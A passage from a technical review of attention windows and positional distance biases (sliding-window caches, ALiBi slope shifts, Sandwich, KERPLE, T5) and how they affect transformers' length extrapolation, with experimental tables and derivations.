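The longer phrase also allowed a test of a weaker kind of relay. If the code is the first of the last 512 tokens, the model can still read it, but not the preceding words that identify it as the secret code. Accuracy averaged 95.8% with the rolling cache and 40.2% with the last window. The code's cache entry evidently contains information from those words, because the model computed the entry while they were still available.

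In the harder test, the prompt begins with an instruction that the secret is whatever follows a certain marker, such as "<Q3>". The marker and the code appear after 32 to 1,024 tokens of filler. The model has to carry the instruction forward to the marker and then the code forward to the question. When the filler was shorter than the window but the cache had dropped the code, Muse Glimmer averaged 95.4% and Mistral 54.2%. In the hardest setting, with at least 512 tokens of filler between instruction and marker, they averaged 62.9% and 39.9%. If a model either retrieves the code or guesses at random, Muse Glimmer retrieved it about half the time in that setting and Mistral about a fifth.

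The distances tested are modest. The code was at most about 768 tokens, or 1.5 windows, from the end of the prompt, and the instruction was at most about 3.5 windows away. Some models can relay a fact over these distances, but Mistral was already close to guessing in the hardest setting. The task is also artificial, with one fact to remember, which is announced in the text, and only four possible answers.

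DeLise and Cromelin suggest that training with windows may teach a model to relay information. The published designs of Mistral and Muse Glimmer include windowed layers. The Qwen2.5 models tested have windows switched off, and Llama 3.1 uses full attention. Model size alone doesn't explain the ranking, since Mistral beat the slightly larger Llama.

But there are only five models, and they also differ in training data, architecture and numerical precision. Their training windows were also much longer than the cache in the test. Muse Glimmer's are 2,048 tokens, and *RATTENTION* gives Mistral's as 4,096. No published design shows that its developers trained it to preserve information after the cache drops the source. Training with a sliding window may not help either. The accuracy of Chen and colleagues' classifier with the window fell from 48% to 37% after they trained the model with it, though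 they suspect overfitting.

Attention sinks are another possible explanation. The rolling cache drops the first tokens of the prompt, which Xiao and colleagues found disastrous for several models trained with full attention. Llama and Qwen may therefore have done badly partly because their attention was disrupted, rather than because their vectors contained no trace of the code. A rolling cache that also kept the first few tokens would help separate these explanations, but DeLise and Cromelin did not test one. They propose testing the training hypothesis more directly by training matched models on the same data, with and without a rolling cache, and comparing them on new distances and content.

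They also argue that studying relays matters for safety, because it helps to know which facts a model can still act on after the text that stated them has left its window. A user who assumes that the model has forgotten everything outside its window could be wrong.

### Why current models mix windowed and full-attention layers

Information from 100,000 tokens back needs at least 49 hops through layers with a 2,048-token window, but only one through a full-attention layer. The full-attention layer can also use the question to select what to retrieve. *what i've been reading* concludes from Xiao's argument that models should alternate windowed and full-attention layers. That conclusion holds even though the claim about depth doesn't, because the measured ranges of about six windows are still far too short for long documents.

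Meta's Muse Glimmer repeats a group of four layers, three with a window of 2,048 tokens followed by one with full attention. On a text of 131,072 tokens, this layout needs about a quarter as much cache as four full-attention layers. Google's Gemma 3 has five windowed layers for each full one, with a window of 1,024 tokens.

*InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a model that has the same three-to-one ratio as Muse Glimmer but starts with a full-attention layer, so every windowed layer receives vectors that already contain information from the whole preceding text. Replacing three out of four full-attention layers with windowed ones lowered the model's quality, even when attention sinks were kept. Making the windowed layers larger recovered the loss. In tests on a smaller model, adding key and value heads to those layers brought it close to the full-attention version, and making each head larger made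 it better than that version. Enlarging the heads in the full-attention layers helped little.

The loss can be severe if windowed layers replace most of the full-attention layers and nothing compensates. Chen and colleagues kept full attention in two of every seven layers and used a sliding window in the others. On RULER, a set of retrieval and reasoning tests on long texts, the average score at 32K tokens was 34.9, compared with 79.2 with full attention in every layer. Replacing the sliding window with PowerAttention raised the score to 50.7.

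*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* tested which layers bring in information from distant text, using models that alternate full-attention layers with either windowed or recurrent ones. Limiting the full-attention layers to about 2,048 tokens at test time made the models much worse at predicting tokens that depend on distant text. Limiting the other layers in the same way made little difference. This was guaranteed for the windowed models, because none of their windows was longer than 2,048 tokens. The result for the recurrent models is more informative, because their layers could in principle have carried information from the whole text.

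The researchers also hid a fact in a long text and trained classifiers to read it from each layer's vector for the last token. Accuracy rose almost entirely at full-attention layers in the middle of the network. The windowed and recurrent layers there added little, and some reduced it. These models had at most about 217 million parameters, so the same pattern may not hold in much larger ones. Cabannes and colleagues found a different pattern in models without full-attention layers, where the recurrent layers did learn to carry distant facts.

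The window size still affects how quickly the full-attention layers learn to retrieve. The heads responsible for retrieval developed later in training with a window of 2,048 tokens than with shorter windows. The proposed explanation is that a long window leaves the full-attention layers little need to learn long-range retrieval, which matches the explanation Cabannes and colleagues gave for recurrent layers. Gradients in Llama-3.1-8B support this, as earlier tokens still had substantial influence between 512 and 2,048 tokens back, but the influence levelled off beyond that. With enough training, models with different windows reached similar long-range performance. Using one full-attention layer in four instead of one in two hurt the smallest models, but the gap closed as the models grew, which fits the three-to-one layouts in current use.

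Model designers usually choose a window to reduce computation. Wang and colleagues report that long windows perform like full attention but save little computation on short texts, while short windows save more but can reduce quality. Li and Cotterell note in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* that restricting attention to nearby tokens can also improve a model's quality.

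Adding even one full-attention layer extends the theoretical receptive field (TRF) to the whole input. A mixed model therefore can't guarantee, as a stack of short windows does, that text beyond a fixed distance has no effect on the prediction. Whether it extrapolates past its training length depends on how the positional encoding in its full-attention layers handles distances longer than those in training.

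## Linear distance biases: what shifting the slopes of ALiBi does

ALiBi (Attention with Linear Biases) limits how far back each head looks without a sharp cut-off. It subtracts a penalty from every attention score, and the penalty grows in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. The method of Press and colleagues uses no other positional encoding. For the token at position i, a head computes

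softmax( qᵢKᵀ / √d + m · [−(i − 1), …, −2, −1, 0] )

where m is the head's slope. The current token gets no penalty, the one before it gets m, and a token 100 places back gets 100m. In a model with H heads, the nth head has the slope 1/2^h, where h = 8n/H. Eight heads therefore have slopes of 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256, and every layer uses the same set.

Press and colleagues found this set of slopes by trying about ten sets by hand. The best sets had slopes between 0 and 1, with more of them near 0. When the model learned its own slopes during training, it extrapolated poorly. The penalties don't increase running time, because the software adds them to the causal mask, which it has to apply anyway.

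*When Attention Goes Blind* (Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues, 2026) lists the published ALiBi models, including BLOOM (176 billion parameters), BloombergGPT, MPT and Baichuan-13B. Nearly all of them use the original slopes. Rotary encoding has since become the usual choice for new models.

### From slope to soft window

The softmax exponentiates each score, so subtracting m·d from the score of a token at distance d multiplies its weight, before normalisation, by e^(−md). This factor falls to 1% when md = ln 100 ≈ 4.6, which gives a head with slope m a soft window of about 4.6/m tokens. If all tokens are equally relevant and the text is long, that window holds 99% of the head's weight.

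Chi and colleagues' models have 12 heads, with soft windows of about 7, 12, 18, 29, 46, 74, 117, 186, 295, 468, 743 and 1,179 tokens. Two of these windows are longer than the training length of 512 tokens.

*Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (Schallon, 2026) gives the penalties for BLOOM-1b7, which has 16 heads. The steepest head subtracts 7.07 from the score of a token 10 places back, leaving 0.09% of its weight. The ninth head subtracts only 0.44 at that distance, leaving 64%, and 4.42 at 100 places, leaving about 1%.

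These windows assume that Chi and colleagues' software added the penalty after dividing the scores by √d, although their printed equation adds it before. Their results support the assumption. With the printed order, the flattest head would subtract only 2 at a distance of 4,096 tokens, so lengthening the text from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens should have changed the predictions a little, but perplexity was the same at both lengths to three digits.

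Unlike a hard window, a soft window depends on the content of the text. A token whose score is 5 higher than the others' extends its reach by 5/m tokens, where m is the head's slope. This is 8 tokens for the steepest of the 12 heads and 1,280 for the flattest, so flat heads can sometimes use text well outside their nominal window. But the extension is finite for any finite score, and *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) gives a short proof that the weight tends to zero as the distance grows.

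In *Positional LSH*, Wolfson and Wagner (2026) proved a more exact link between ALiBi and windows. Suppose a text is cut into blocks of the same random length b, from a random starting point, and tokens attend only within their own block, with no penalty for distance. If b is greater than d, the cut separates two tokens d places apart with probability d/b. When b follows a gamma distribution with a mean of 2/m, the two tokens share a block with probability e^(−md), which is ALiBi's factor. Averaging many such masks therefore reproduces ALiBi's bias. The mean block length is about 3 tokens for the steepest of the 12 heads and 512 for the flattest. Wolfson and Wagner use this result to approximate ALiBi on long texts by running many short windows.

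Computers round very small attention weights to exactly zero. In BLOOM, Schröder and colleagues calculate that this happens 124 tokens back for the steepest head and 22,358 tokens back for the flattest. For a token at position 2,048, about 36% of the weights are zero, averaged over heads. They suspected that this harmed ALiBi models, so they trained models whose penalty stopped growing before any weight could reach zero. The results barely changed. This may be because the weights were already too small to matter. By the soft-window calculation, the penalty at 124 tokens has reduced the steepest head's weights by a factor of about 10³⁸.

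### Shifting every slope

Chi and colleagues tested how the slopes affect extrapolation by adding the same number to h in every head. Adding 1 halves every slope and doubles every soft window. They trained each model on sequences of 512 tokens, and the table gives its perplexity at several evaluation lengths. The soft windows and the number of heads whose soft windows exceed 512 tokens follow from the formula.

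| Shift of h | Soft windows, steepest to flattest | Heads over 512 | ArXiv, 512 | ArXiv, 1,024 | ArXiv, 2,048 | ArXiv, 8,192 | Web, 512 | Web, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 to 147 | 0 | 5.76 | 7.15 | 7.15 | 7.15 | 18.6 | 21.6 |
| 0 | 7 to 1,179 | 2 | 5.57 | 5.64 | 5.94 | 5.95 | 19.0 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 29 to 4,716 | 5 | 5.50 | 5.31 | 5.89 | 5.92 | 19.5 | 20.5 |
| 4 | 117 to 18,900 | 8 | 5.63 | 5.81 | 6.92 | 6.94 | 20.0 | 29.4 |
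| 6 | 468 to 75,500 | 11 | 5.70 | 55.4 | 94.4 | 96.0 | 20.5 | 299 |
| 8 | 1,870 to 302,000 | 12 | 5.70 | 55.4 | 94.4 | 96.0 | 20.5 | 299 |

Shifting the slopes makes little difference at 512 tokens. Perplexity on ArXiv ranges from 5.50 to 5.76, a spread smaller than the variation between random seeds, which is about 0.33 for unshifted ALiBi. The differences are much larger on long texts. Perplexity at 8,192 tokens is 7% higher than at 512 for the unshifted model, 8% higher for a shift of 2, 23% higher for a shift of 4, and nearly 17 times as high for a shift of 6.

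The number of heads with soft windows over 512 tokens explains most of this. A head with a shorter window puts almost all of its weight on distances that occurred in training. A head with a much longer window also gives weight to distances that did not, and on a text of 8,192 tokens it may spread its attention over 16 times as many tokens as in training. Performance holds up with two or five such heads, drops somewhat with eight, and collapses with eleven.

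The count fails for a shift of −3. No head in that model has a soft window longer than 147 tokens, yet its perplexity rises by 24%, more than the unshifted model's does. All of the increase happens between 512 and 1,024 tokens. Tokens that far back could influence the prediction only through intermediate tokens, over several layers.

The last two rows are identical at every length on both datasets, and they also match the results for a model in the next experiment in which every head has h = 8. Separately trained models would not normally agree so closely. If the software limited h to 8, the model with a shift of 8 would be the same as that model. A limit would also explain why its perplexity stays at 96.0 from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, even though the intended slopes would barely penalise the extra text. But the model with a shift of 6 would still differ, so a copying error is also possible.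 The head counts in the table hold either way, because a head with h = 8 already has a window longer than 512 tokens. It is safer to treat the two rows as one collapse than as two independent ones.

The small decline in unshifted ALiBi's performance at longer lengths is reproducible. Chi and colleagues trained it with five random seeds on each of three datasets. Between 512 and 2,048 tokens, average perplexity rose from 5.25 to 5.58 on ArXiv, from 2.83 to 3.01 on computer code, and from 22.8 to 23.5 on web text. It then stayed the same up to 8,192 tokens.

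### One slope for every head

ALiBi's heads have different slopes, and this variety might explain why the model extrapolates. To test this, Chi and colleagues gave all 12 heads the same slope.

| h in every head | Soft window | ArXiv, 512 | ArXiv, 1,024 | ArXiv, 8,192 | Web, 512 | Web, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9.45 | 9.20 | 9.21 | 32.7 | 32.9 |
| 2 | 18 | 6.65 | 7.01 | 7.08 | 22.2 | 23.2 |
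| 4 | 74 | 5.85 | 8.66 | 8.66 | 19.7 | 24.9 |
| 6 | 295 | 5.60 | 25.4 | 31.8 | 19.7 | 165 |
| 8 | 1,179 | 5.70 | 55.4 | 96.0 | 20.5 | 299 |

Models with steep slopes extrapolate even when the slopes are all the same, while models with flat slopes collapse. In the first experiment, the models with shifts of 6 and 8 collapsed although their slopes varied. Chi and colleagues concluded that the size of the slopes matters more than their variety. As with hard windows, they noted, the models that extrapolate predict badly even at 512 tokens, and the models that predict well at 512 tokens fail on longer texts.

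In *Wavelet-based Positional Representation for Long Context*, Oka, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same experiment. Their attention maps of an eight-head ALiBi model show that the heads act as windows of different sizes, with smaller slopes giving wider windows. They take the higher perplexity with a single slope as evidence that ALiBi works partly because it combines several window sizes.

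The two readings are compatible. The size of the slopes largely determines whether a model collapses, but no single slope both predicts well at 512 tokens and stays stable beyond that length. With h = 6, perplexity at 512 tokens is 5.60, about the same as for standard ALiBi, but it rises to 31.8 on long texts. At 8,192 tokens, the best single slope gives a perplexity of 7.08, compared with 5.95 for standard ALiBi. Steep heads also seem to protect a model that has some flat ones. A shift of 2 leaves five heads with windows over 512 tokens and does little harm, whereas the model with h = 6 has none and still fails.

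Adding up the distances covered in successive layers helps explain that failure. If all tokens are equally relevant and there are no shortcut connections, 99% of the influence after 12 layers comes from roughly the last 21.5/m tokens. This is about 1,370 tokens for h = 6, well over the training length, and about 340 for h = 4. The calculation therefore correctly predicts failure for h = 6 but not the 48% rise for h = 4. Trained heads do not treat all tokens as equally relevant, so some influence may come from further back.

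The model with h = 0 has a slope of 1, so a token 512 places back carries a total penalty of at least 512, whether its information arrives in one attention step or twelve. Such a token should have no influence, yet perplexity fell from 9.45 at 512 tokens to 9.20 at 1,024, so something other than attention to distant text must have changed with length. Rounding is one possibility, because Chi and colleagues trained in a 16-bit number format. Changes of a few percent in these experiments, including part of the 7% rise for unshifted ALiBi, may therefore have nothing to do with distant tokens.

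### Comparing the gradients with the coverage rule

Chi and colleagues measured empirical receptive fields (ERFs) for the shifted models on inputs of 2,048 tokens. The model with a shift of −3 had an ERF of 768 tokens. Every other model, including the unshifted one, had an ERF of 2,048 tokens, the most the method can return.

The value for a shift of −3 is about five times the model's widest soft window, similar to the 4.8 to 6.4 windows the same method gave for hard-windowed models. If all the influence passes through the flattest head, the calculation for 12 layers gives about 680 tokens, which would round up to 768 on the 256-token grid that Chi and colleagues appear to have used.

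All six ERFs are longer than the training length of 512 tokens. The coverage rule, under which a model extrapolates if its training length is at least its ERF, therefore predicts that none of the six models extrapolates. The prediction is correct if any rise in perplexity counts as failure. But Chi and colleagues describe unshifted ALiBi as extrapolating, and its perplexity does stay close to its value at 512 tokens.

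If we allow a rise of 10%, the rule orders the models wrongly. The models with shifts of 0 and 2 pass with an ERF of at least 2,048, while the model with a shift of −3 fails with an ERF of 768. The ERF also doesn't distinguish a mild decline from a collapse, because the unshifted model and the model with a shift of 6 have the same reported ERF. For hard windows, the rule seemed to work partly because every model with an ERF over 512 clearly failed.

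Part of the problem is the 99% threshold. In the unshifted model, two long-window heads in every layer can supply enough small gradients from distant tokens to push the ERF to its maximum, even though most of the influence comes from recent tokens. In a model with eleven such heads, distant tokens may account for a large share of the influence, but the ERF would still be 2,048. The full gradient curves differ, and Chi and colleagues observed that models with steeper slopes concentrate more on nearby tokens.

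### Training the collapsed model on longer texts

The coverage rule also implies that training on longer sequences should fix a model that fails. Chi and colleagues tried this with a shift of 6, training on sequences of 1,024 tokens in their 2022 draft and 2,048 in the published paper. The table gives perplexity on ArXiv.

| Training length | Perplexity at that length | Perplexity at 8,192 | Heads with longer soft windows |
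|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.70 | 96.0 | 11 |
| 1,024 | 4.9 | 39.4 | 10 |
| 2,048 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 8 |

Training on 1,024 tokens reduced the damage, but perplexity on web text still rose from 18.2 at 1,024 tokens to 169 at 8,192. The 2022 draft attributes this to ALiBi's soft limit, which constrains the model too little when slopes are small. A model with a hard window of 160 tokens extrapolated fully after the same change.

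Training on 2,048 tokens prevented the collapse, but perplexity still rose about 40%, from 4.4 at 2,048 tokens to 6.2 at 4,096, and then stayed at 6.2. This increase is larger than the 24% rise for a shift of −3, which counts as a failure in the first experiment.

The repair therefore supports the general idea that training on longer sequences helps, but it only weakly supports the rule. The training length equals the measured ERF only because the ERF could not exceed 2,048. By the formula, eight of the 12 heads still have windows longer than 2,048 tokens. A shift of 4 with a training length of 512 gives the same number, because the windows and the training length are both a quarter as long. In both cases perplexity rises moderately and performance doesn't collapse.

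At 8,192 tokens, the repaired model is also slightly worse than the original, unshifted ALiBi (6.2 against 5.95), which had trained on sequences a quarter as long. The repaired model uses more context within its training length, where its 4.4 is much better than 5.57, but it loses that advantage as soon as the text gets longer.

### Why flat perplexity allows a fixed cache

The perplexity of unshifted ALiBi stays the same to two decimal places beyond about 2,048 tokens, which suggests that the model ignores the extra text. If that text influenced its predictions, some would improve and others would get worse, and the average would almost certainly move. We would expect this from the slopes, because even the flattest head subtracts 8 from the attention score at a distance of 2,048 tokens, leaving 0.03% of the weight, and 16 at 4,096, leaving about 0.00001%.

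Press and colleagues had suspected this of their own models. When every prediction had 3,072 tokens of context, the model trained on 512 tokens had a perplexity of 18.30, compared with 16.96 for one trained on 3,072. The distant text was useful, but the model trained on 512 tokens could not benefit from it.

The same pattern appeared at a larger scale. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on sequences of 512 tokens, had a perplexity of 9.79 on separate pieces of 512 tokens, 9.30 on pieces of 1,024 and 9.54 on pieces of 2,048. Perplexity rose between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens even though the early token curse weakens with longer pieces, so the added distant text probably made some predictions worse.

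If a model ignores text more than 2,048 tokens back, the software that runs it doesn't need to store that text. Chi and colleagues tested this by keeping only the latest 2,048 entries in the KV cache and dropping the oldest one for each new token, without recomputing anything.

| Dataset | Attending to all 8,192 tokens | Cache of 2,048, text of 8,192 | Cache of 2,048, text of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
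| Web text | 23.5 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| ArXiv | 5.58 | 5.59 | 5.59 |
| Code | 3.01 | 3.01 | 3.01 |

The cache loses essentially nothing, and for a text of 16,384 tokens it reduces the query–key comparisons per head and layer from about 134 million to 31 million. A model with absolute positions can't use this shortcut, because dropping the oldest token changes the position of every remaining one, so the software has to recompute the whole window.

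The result does not carry over to every ALiBi model. In Xiao and colleagues' tests of attention sinks, a plain window of the same size ruined the predictions of MPT-7B. The training lengths may explain the difference. Chi and colleagues' models were trained on 512 tokens, so they could not have learned to rely on a first token 2,048 places back. MPT-7B was trained on 2,048 tokens, so its heads may have learned scores high enough to outweigh the penalty at that distance. Schallon also found that a notable fraction of heads in BLOOM attend mostly to the token that marks the beginning of the text.

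### ALiBi in larger models and in retrieval

Schröder and colleagues measured perplexity on web documents of up to 8,192 tokens for three released models: BLOOM (560 million parameters), Falcon-RW (7 billion) and MPT (7 billion). All three were trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Their perplexity rose slowly, then sharply from about 3,000 tokens, so none extrapolated as far as Chi and colleagues' small models did.

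Counting the heads whose soft window exceeds the training length would not have predicted this, because there are none. All three models use the standard slopes, so their longest soft window is about 1,179 tokens, which is within the training length. Schröder and colleagues also found no link with the share of weights that had rounded to zero, although that share closely followed their calculation. Their test could not separate the effect of unfamiliar length from other causes.

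Passkey retrieval results suggest that these models do sometimes use distant text. For distances between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, Falcon-RW scored 0.51 and MPT 0.50 on a scale where 1 means a correct answer at every distance. At 3,000 tokens, the flattest head subtracts about 12 from the attention score, so a passkey must either have a much higher score than ordinary text or reach the answer through intermediate tokens. These cases are rare, so they would hardly affect average perplexity.

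To test the slopes, Schröder and colleagues trained models of 148 million parameters on sequences of 2,048 tokens, with five random seeds for each set of slopes. Besides passkeys, they tested "needle" retrieval, which hides the fact in a real document, where the model has more plausible text to confuse it with. The slopes they chose determine the soft windows below.

| Slopes | Soft windows | Passkey, up to 2,048 | Passkey, beyond | Needle, up to 2,048 | Needle, beyond |
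|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | about 7 to 27 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Flatter, narrow range | about 110 to 220 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Wide range | about 1 to 220 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Standard ALiBi | about 7 to 1,179 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.13 |

The model with steep slopes still found most passkeys within the training length, although none of its heads could attend more than a few dozen tokens back. The information must have travelled through several layers, which fits Schröder and colleagues' finding that models with fewer layers did worse on retrieval. All four designs mostly failed beyond the training length.

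Standard ALiBi, the only one of the four designs with soft windows over 1,000 tokens, was clearly best at finding needles. When the researchers disabled either its steepest or its flattest heads, retrieval almost disappeared. The variety of slopes therefore matters more for this task than Chi and colleagues' perplexity experiments suggested. The four designs scored within two percentage points of each other on ordinary benchmarks of common sense, question answering and language, so none of those benchmarks would have revealed this difference.

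## Logarithmic distance biases, and predicting the receptive field from the formula

ALiBi subtracts the same amount from the attention score for every extra token of distance, so even the head with the smallest slope ignores ordinary text a few thousand tokens back. A logarithmic bias subtracts the same amount each time the distance grows tenfold. This penalty grows so slowly that tokens thousands of places back keep some weight. Models with such biases have receptive fields far longer than their training length. Yet several predict long texts as well as short ones, which is a problem for the coverage rule.

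### Sandwich

Chi and colleagues built one of these biases, Sandwich, out of the sinusoidal encoding of the original transformer. That encoding gives position m a vector pₘ of sines and cosines of m, each with its own wavelength, and adds it to the token's embedding eₘ. The score between positions m and n then comes from the product

(W_q(eₘ + pₘ)) · (W_k(eₙ + pₙ))

where W_q and W_k are the learned query and key matrices. Multiplied out, this has a part that depends only on content, a part that depends only on position, and two cross terms that mix them. Chi and colleagues drop the cross terms and replace the position part with the plain inner product pₘ · pₙ. Because cos a cos b + sin a sin b = cos(a − b), that product is

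pₘ · pₙ = Σ cos( (m − n) / 10000^(2i/d̄) ), summed over i from 1 to d̄/2

which depends only on the distance m − n. An absolute encoding has become a relative one with nothing to learn. The size d̄ is a free choice, separate from the size of the model's own vectors. Chi and colleagues use 128, which gives 64 cosines. At distance zero every cosine is 1, so the sum has its maximum of 64, and a head's bias is

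(pₘ · pₙ − 64) / h

with h running from 0.67 to 8 over the 12 heads, as in ALiBi. Subtracting 64 makes the bias zero at the current token but has no effect on attention, since the softmax ignores a constant added to all of a head's scores. Dividing by h is what makes the heads differ.

Each cosine has its own scale, from about 1.2 tokens to 10,000. When the distance is much shorter than the scale, the cosine stays close to 1. When it is much longer, the cosine swings between −1 and 1 and averages zero. The sum therefore falls by about 1 for each scale that the distance passes. The scales are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, 16 to every factor of ten, so the sum falls by about 16 between 10 and 100 tokens and by another 16 between 100 and 1,000. For h = 8, the bias falls by about 2 each time.

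Chi and colleagues fitted a curve to the head with h = 8 and got −0.825 · ln(1 + distance) − 0.8, which drops by 1.9 each time 1 + distance grows tenfold. The table compares this curve's penalty with that of ALiBi's flattest head.

| Distance | Sandwich, h = 8 (fitted) | ALiBi, h = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 3.9 |
| 8,000 | 8.2 | 31 |

Sandwich penalises distance more than ALiBi up to about 1,800 tokens and much less after that.

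### KERPLE and T5

*KERPLE* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2022) had already derived a logarithmic bias in a different way. Its bias is −r₁ · ln(1 + r₂ · distance). Each head learns its own r₁ and r₂, which all layers share, so a 12-head model needs only 24 extra parameters. With r₁ = 0.825 and r₂ = 1, the bias equals the fitted Sandwich curve.

The derivation starts from conditionally positive definite kernels. These functions behave like minus the squared distance between two points in some space, possibly infinite-dimensional. Adding a large enough constant turns such a function into an inner product, and the constant doesn't change the softmax output. Any bias in this class is therefore equivalent to an inner product between two position vectors, which is the starting point for Sandwich. The class also contains ALiBi's linear penalty and penalties that grow as a power of the distance, with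 an exponent of at most 2. In the KERPLE paper, the logarithm gave lower perplexity than the powers in nearly all tests.

T5, a Google language model, has a more flexible bias. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the T5 paper, gives each head a learned number for each of 32 ranges of distance. In the version for left-to-right models, each of the 16 shortest distances has its own number. The ranges then widen logarithmically up to 128 tokens, and all longer distances share one number, so a token 200 places back gets the same bias as one 8,000 places back. A T5 head can give a middle distance the largest bias, which a KERPLE head cannot, because KERPLE's logarithmic bias only falls with distance.

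### Perplexity and gradients

The table gives the average perplexity of models that Chi and colleagues trained with each bias on 512-token sequences, using five random seeds.

| Bias | ArXiv, 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | Web, 512 | Web, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 5.27 | 5.05 | 5.02 | 5.15 | 5.28 | 23.5 | 24.7 |
| Fitted log curve | 5.33 | 5.13 | 5.15 | 5.33 | 5.45 | 23.2 | 24.0 |
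| KERPLE | 5.22 | 4.95 | 4.83 | 4.84 | 4.90 | 22.6 | 22.3 |
| T5 | 5.16 | 4.91 | 4.92 | 5.35 | 6.74 | 22.6 | 38.6 |
| ALiBi | 5.25 | 5.41 | 5.58 | 5.58 | 5.58 | 22.8 | 23.5 |

On ArXiv, Sandwich improves up to 2,048 tokens and is back at its starting value by 8,192. KERPLE stays below its starting value on both datasets. T5 is the best of the five at 512 and 1,024 tokens of ArXiv, but it ends 31% above its starting value on ArXiv and 71% above on web text. ALiBi does better than Sandwich on web text from 4,096 tokens on. KERPLE's advantage may partly reflect its learned parameters, so Chi and colleagues advise against comparing it or T5 with the biases that have no learned parameters.

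On a text of 2,048 tokens, the latest 512 hold only about 60% of Sandwich's total gradient, and KERPLE and T5 show a similar pattern. On average, each of the other 1,536 tokens has about 22% as much gradient as one of the latest 512. The empirical receptive field (ERF) at the 99% threshold must therefore be far longer than 512, so the coverage rule predicts failure. But Sandwich's perplexity is 5% lower at 2,048 tokens than at 512. Covering the ERF may be needed for ALiBi and hard windows, but it isn't needed in general.

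Truncation results support the gradient measurements. Chi and colleagues ran Sandwich with a KV cache of only the latest 2,048 tokens, a limit that did not worsen ALiBi's performance. On ArXiv texts of 4,096 tokens, this raised perplexity from 5.15 to 5.31, so the model had been using text more than 2,048 tokens back. On web texts of 8,192 tokens, it lowered perplexity from 24.7 to 24.1, so the more distant text had been making predictions worse.

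Chi and colleagues ran a similar check on computer code in the KERPLE paper. They plotted perplexity at each position of a 4,096-token text for their model and for a copy restricted to a 512-token window. The unrestricted model was better, and it kept improving to the end of the text. T5 roughly matched the windowed copy after position 3,000, and ALiBi was worse than the windowed copy at almost every position.

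### The averaging explanation

Chi and colleagues suggest that a model can cope with distances it never met in training by averaging over distant tokens. Sandwich's curve falls quickly over nearby tokens and then flattens, so tokens hundreds of places back get similar weights and the head returns something close to their average. Averaging many noisy vectors gives a result less noisy than any one of them. The curve is already nearly flat between 256 and 512 tokens back, so the model can learn to use this average in training, and on a longer text it only has to average over more tokens. They think ALiBi's heads can't do this because they either drop distant tokens or reach much too far. They attribute the eventual rise in perplexity to noise that returns when the head averages over too many tokens.

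They do not test this directly, for example by replacing the distant tokens' vectors with their mean and checking whether the predictions change. The explanation is also hard to refute as it stands, because it allows perplexity to fall or rise with length and does not give the length at which the direction changes. The contrast with ALiBi is weaker than it sounds, because the two differ mainly beyond the training length. Between 256 and 512 tokens back, the weights fall by a factor of 1.8 in Sandwich's flattest head and 2.7 in ALiBi's, so both heads could learn something like an average there. From 512 to 8,192 tokens, the weights fall by another factor of 10 in Sandwich's head and 10¹³ in ALiBi's.

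The eventual rise may have a simpler cause. A head's weights add up to one, so every token added to the text takes weight from the others. If all tokens are equally relevant, Sandwich's flattest head moves 47% of its weight from the nearest 512 tokens to more distant ones when the text grows to 8,192 tokens. The effect is larger in T5, because its shared range holds 384 tokens in a text of 512 and 8,064 in a text of 8,192. A head that gave this range 20% of its weight in training would give it 84% on the longer text.

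Some of the same researchers later found this dilution in larger T5 models. *Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation* (Chi, Fan and Rudnicky, 2023) measured attention in Flan-T5-XL on three retrieval tasks. When the input for one task was lengthened from 512 to about 15,000 tokens, the largest attention weight in a head fell from 0.28 to 0.12 on average. The average entropy rose from 3.47 to 6.63, which corresponds to spreading attention evenly over about 760 tokens instead of 32.

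They then sharpened the attention without any training by dividing all scores by a temperature below 1, which makes large weights larger. They chose the temperature that restored the average largest weight to its value at 512 tokens. The table shows perplexity for two versions of T5 adapted to ordinary language modelling.

| Model | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 | 8,192 | 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XL | 28.3 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
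| T5-XL, sharpened | 30.2 | 36.0 | 41.7 | 50.0 |
| T5-XXL | 109 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| T5-XXL, sharpened | 32.2 | 29.7 | 36.6 | 44.3 |

Applying a single temperature to every head prevents the collapse, which is good evidence that diluted attention causes it. Perplexity still climbs afterwards, so dilution is probably not the only problem. Calculating the temperature from the two lengths alone was less reliable, and T5-XXL's perplexity jumped to 246 at 8,192 tokens with this method.

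This is only indirect evidence about Sandwich, because these models read their input in both directions and collapse far more severely than the small T5-style model in the earlier table. Still, under the averaging explanation we would expect flatter attention over a long text to be harmless or helpful, at least at first, whereas here undoing the flattening repaired the model.

The sharpened models also benefited somewhat from distant text. A small T5-family code model completed 21.7% of lines exactly on inputs of 3,000 to 4,000 tokens, compared with 19.3% when Chi and colleagues gave it only the latest 768 tokens, its training length.

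### When the weights have a finite sum

In *Exploring Transformer Extrapolation*, Zhen Qin, Yiran Zhong and Hui Deng look for a condition on the bias formula that can be checked before training a model. Let b_t be the exponential of the bias at distance t, which is the factor by which the bias multiplies a token's weight before normalisation. They claim that a transformer extrapolates if the sum b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + … over all distances is finite.

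The proof, slightly rearranged, goes as follows. Suppose the content part of a score always lies between −S and S. The tokens at distance j or more then have a combined unnormalised weight of at most e^S · (b_j + b_{j+1} + …), while the current token alone has at least e^(−S) · b₀. The share of attention that goes to the distant tokens is therefore at most

e^(2S) · (b_j + b_{j+1} + …) / b₀

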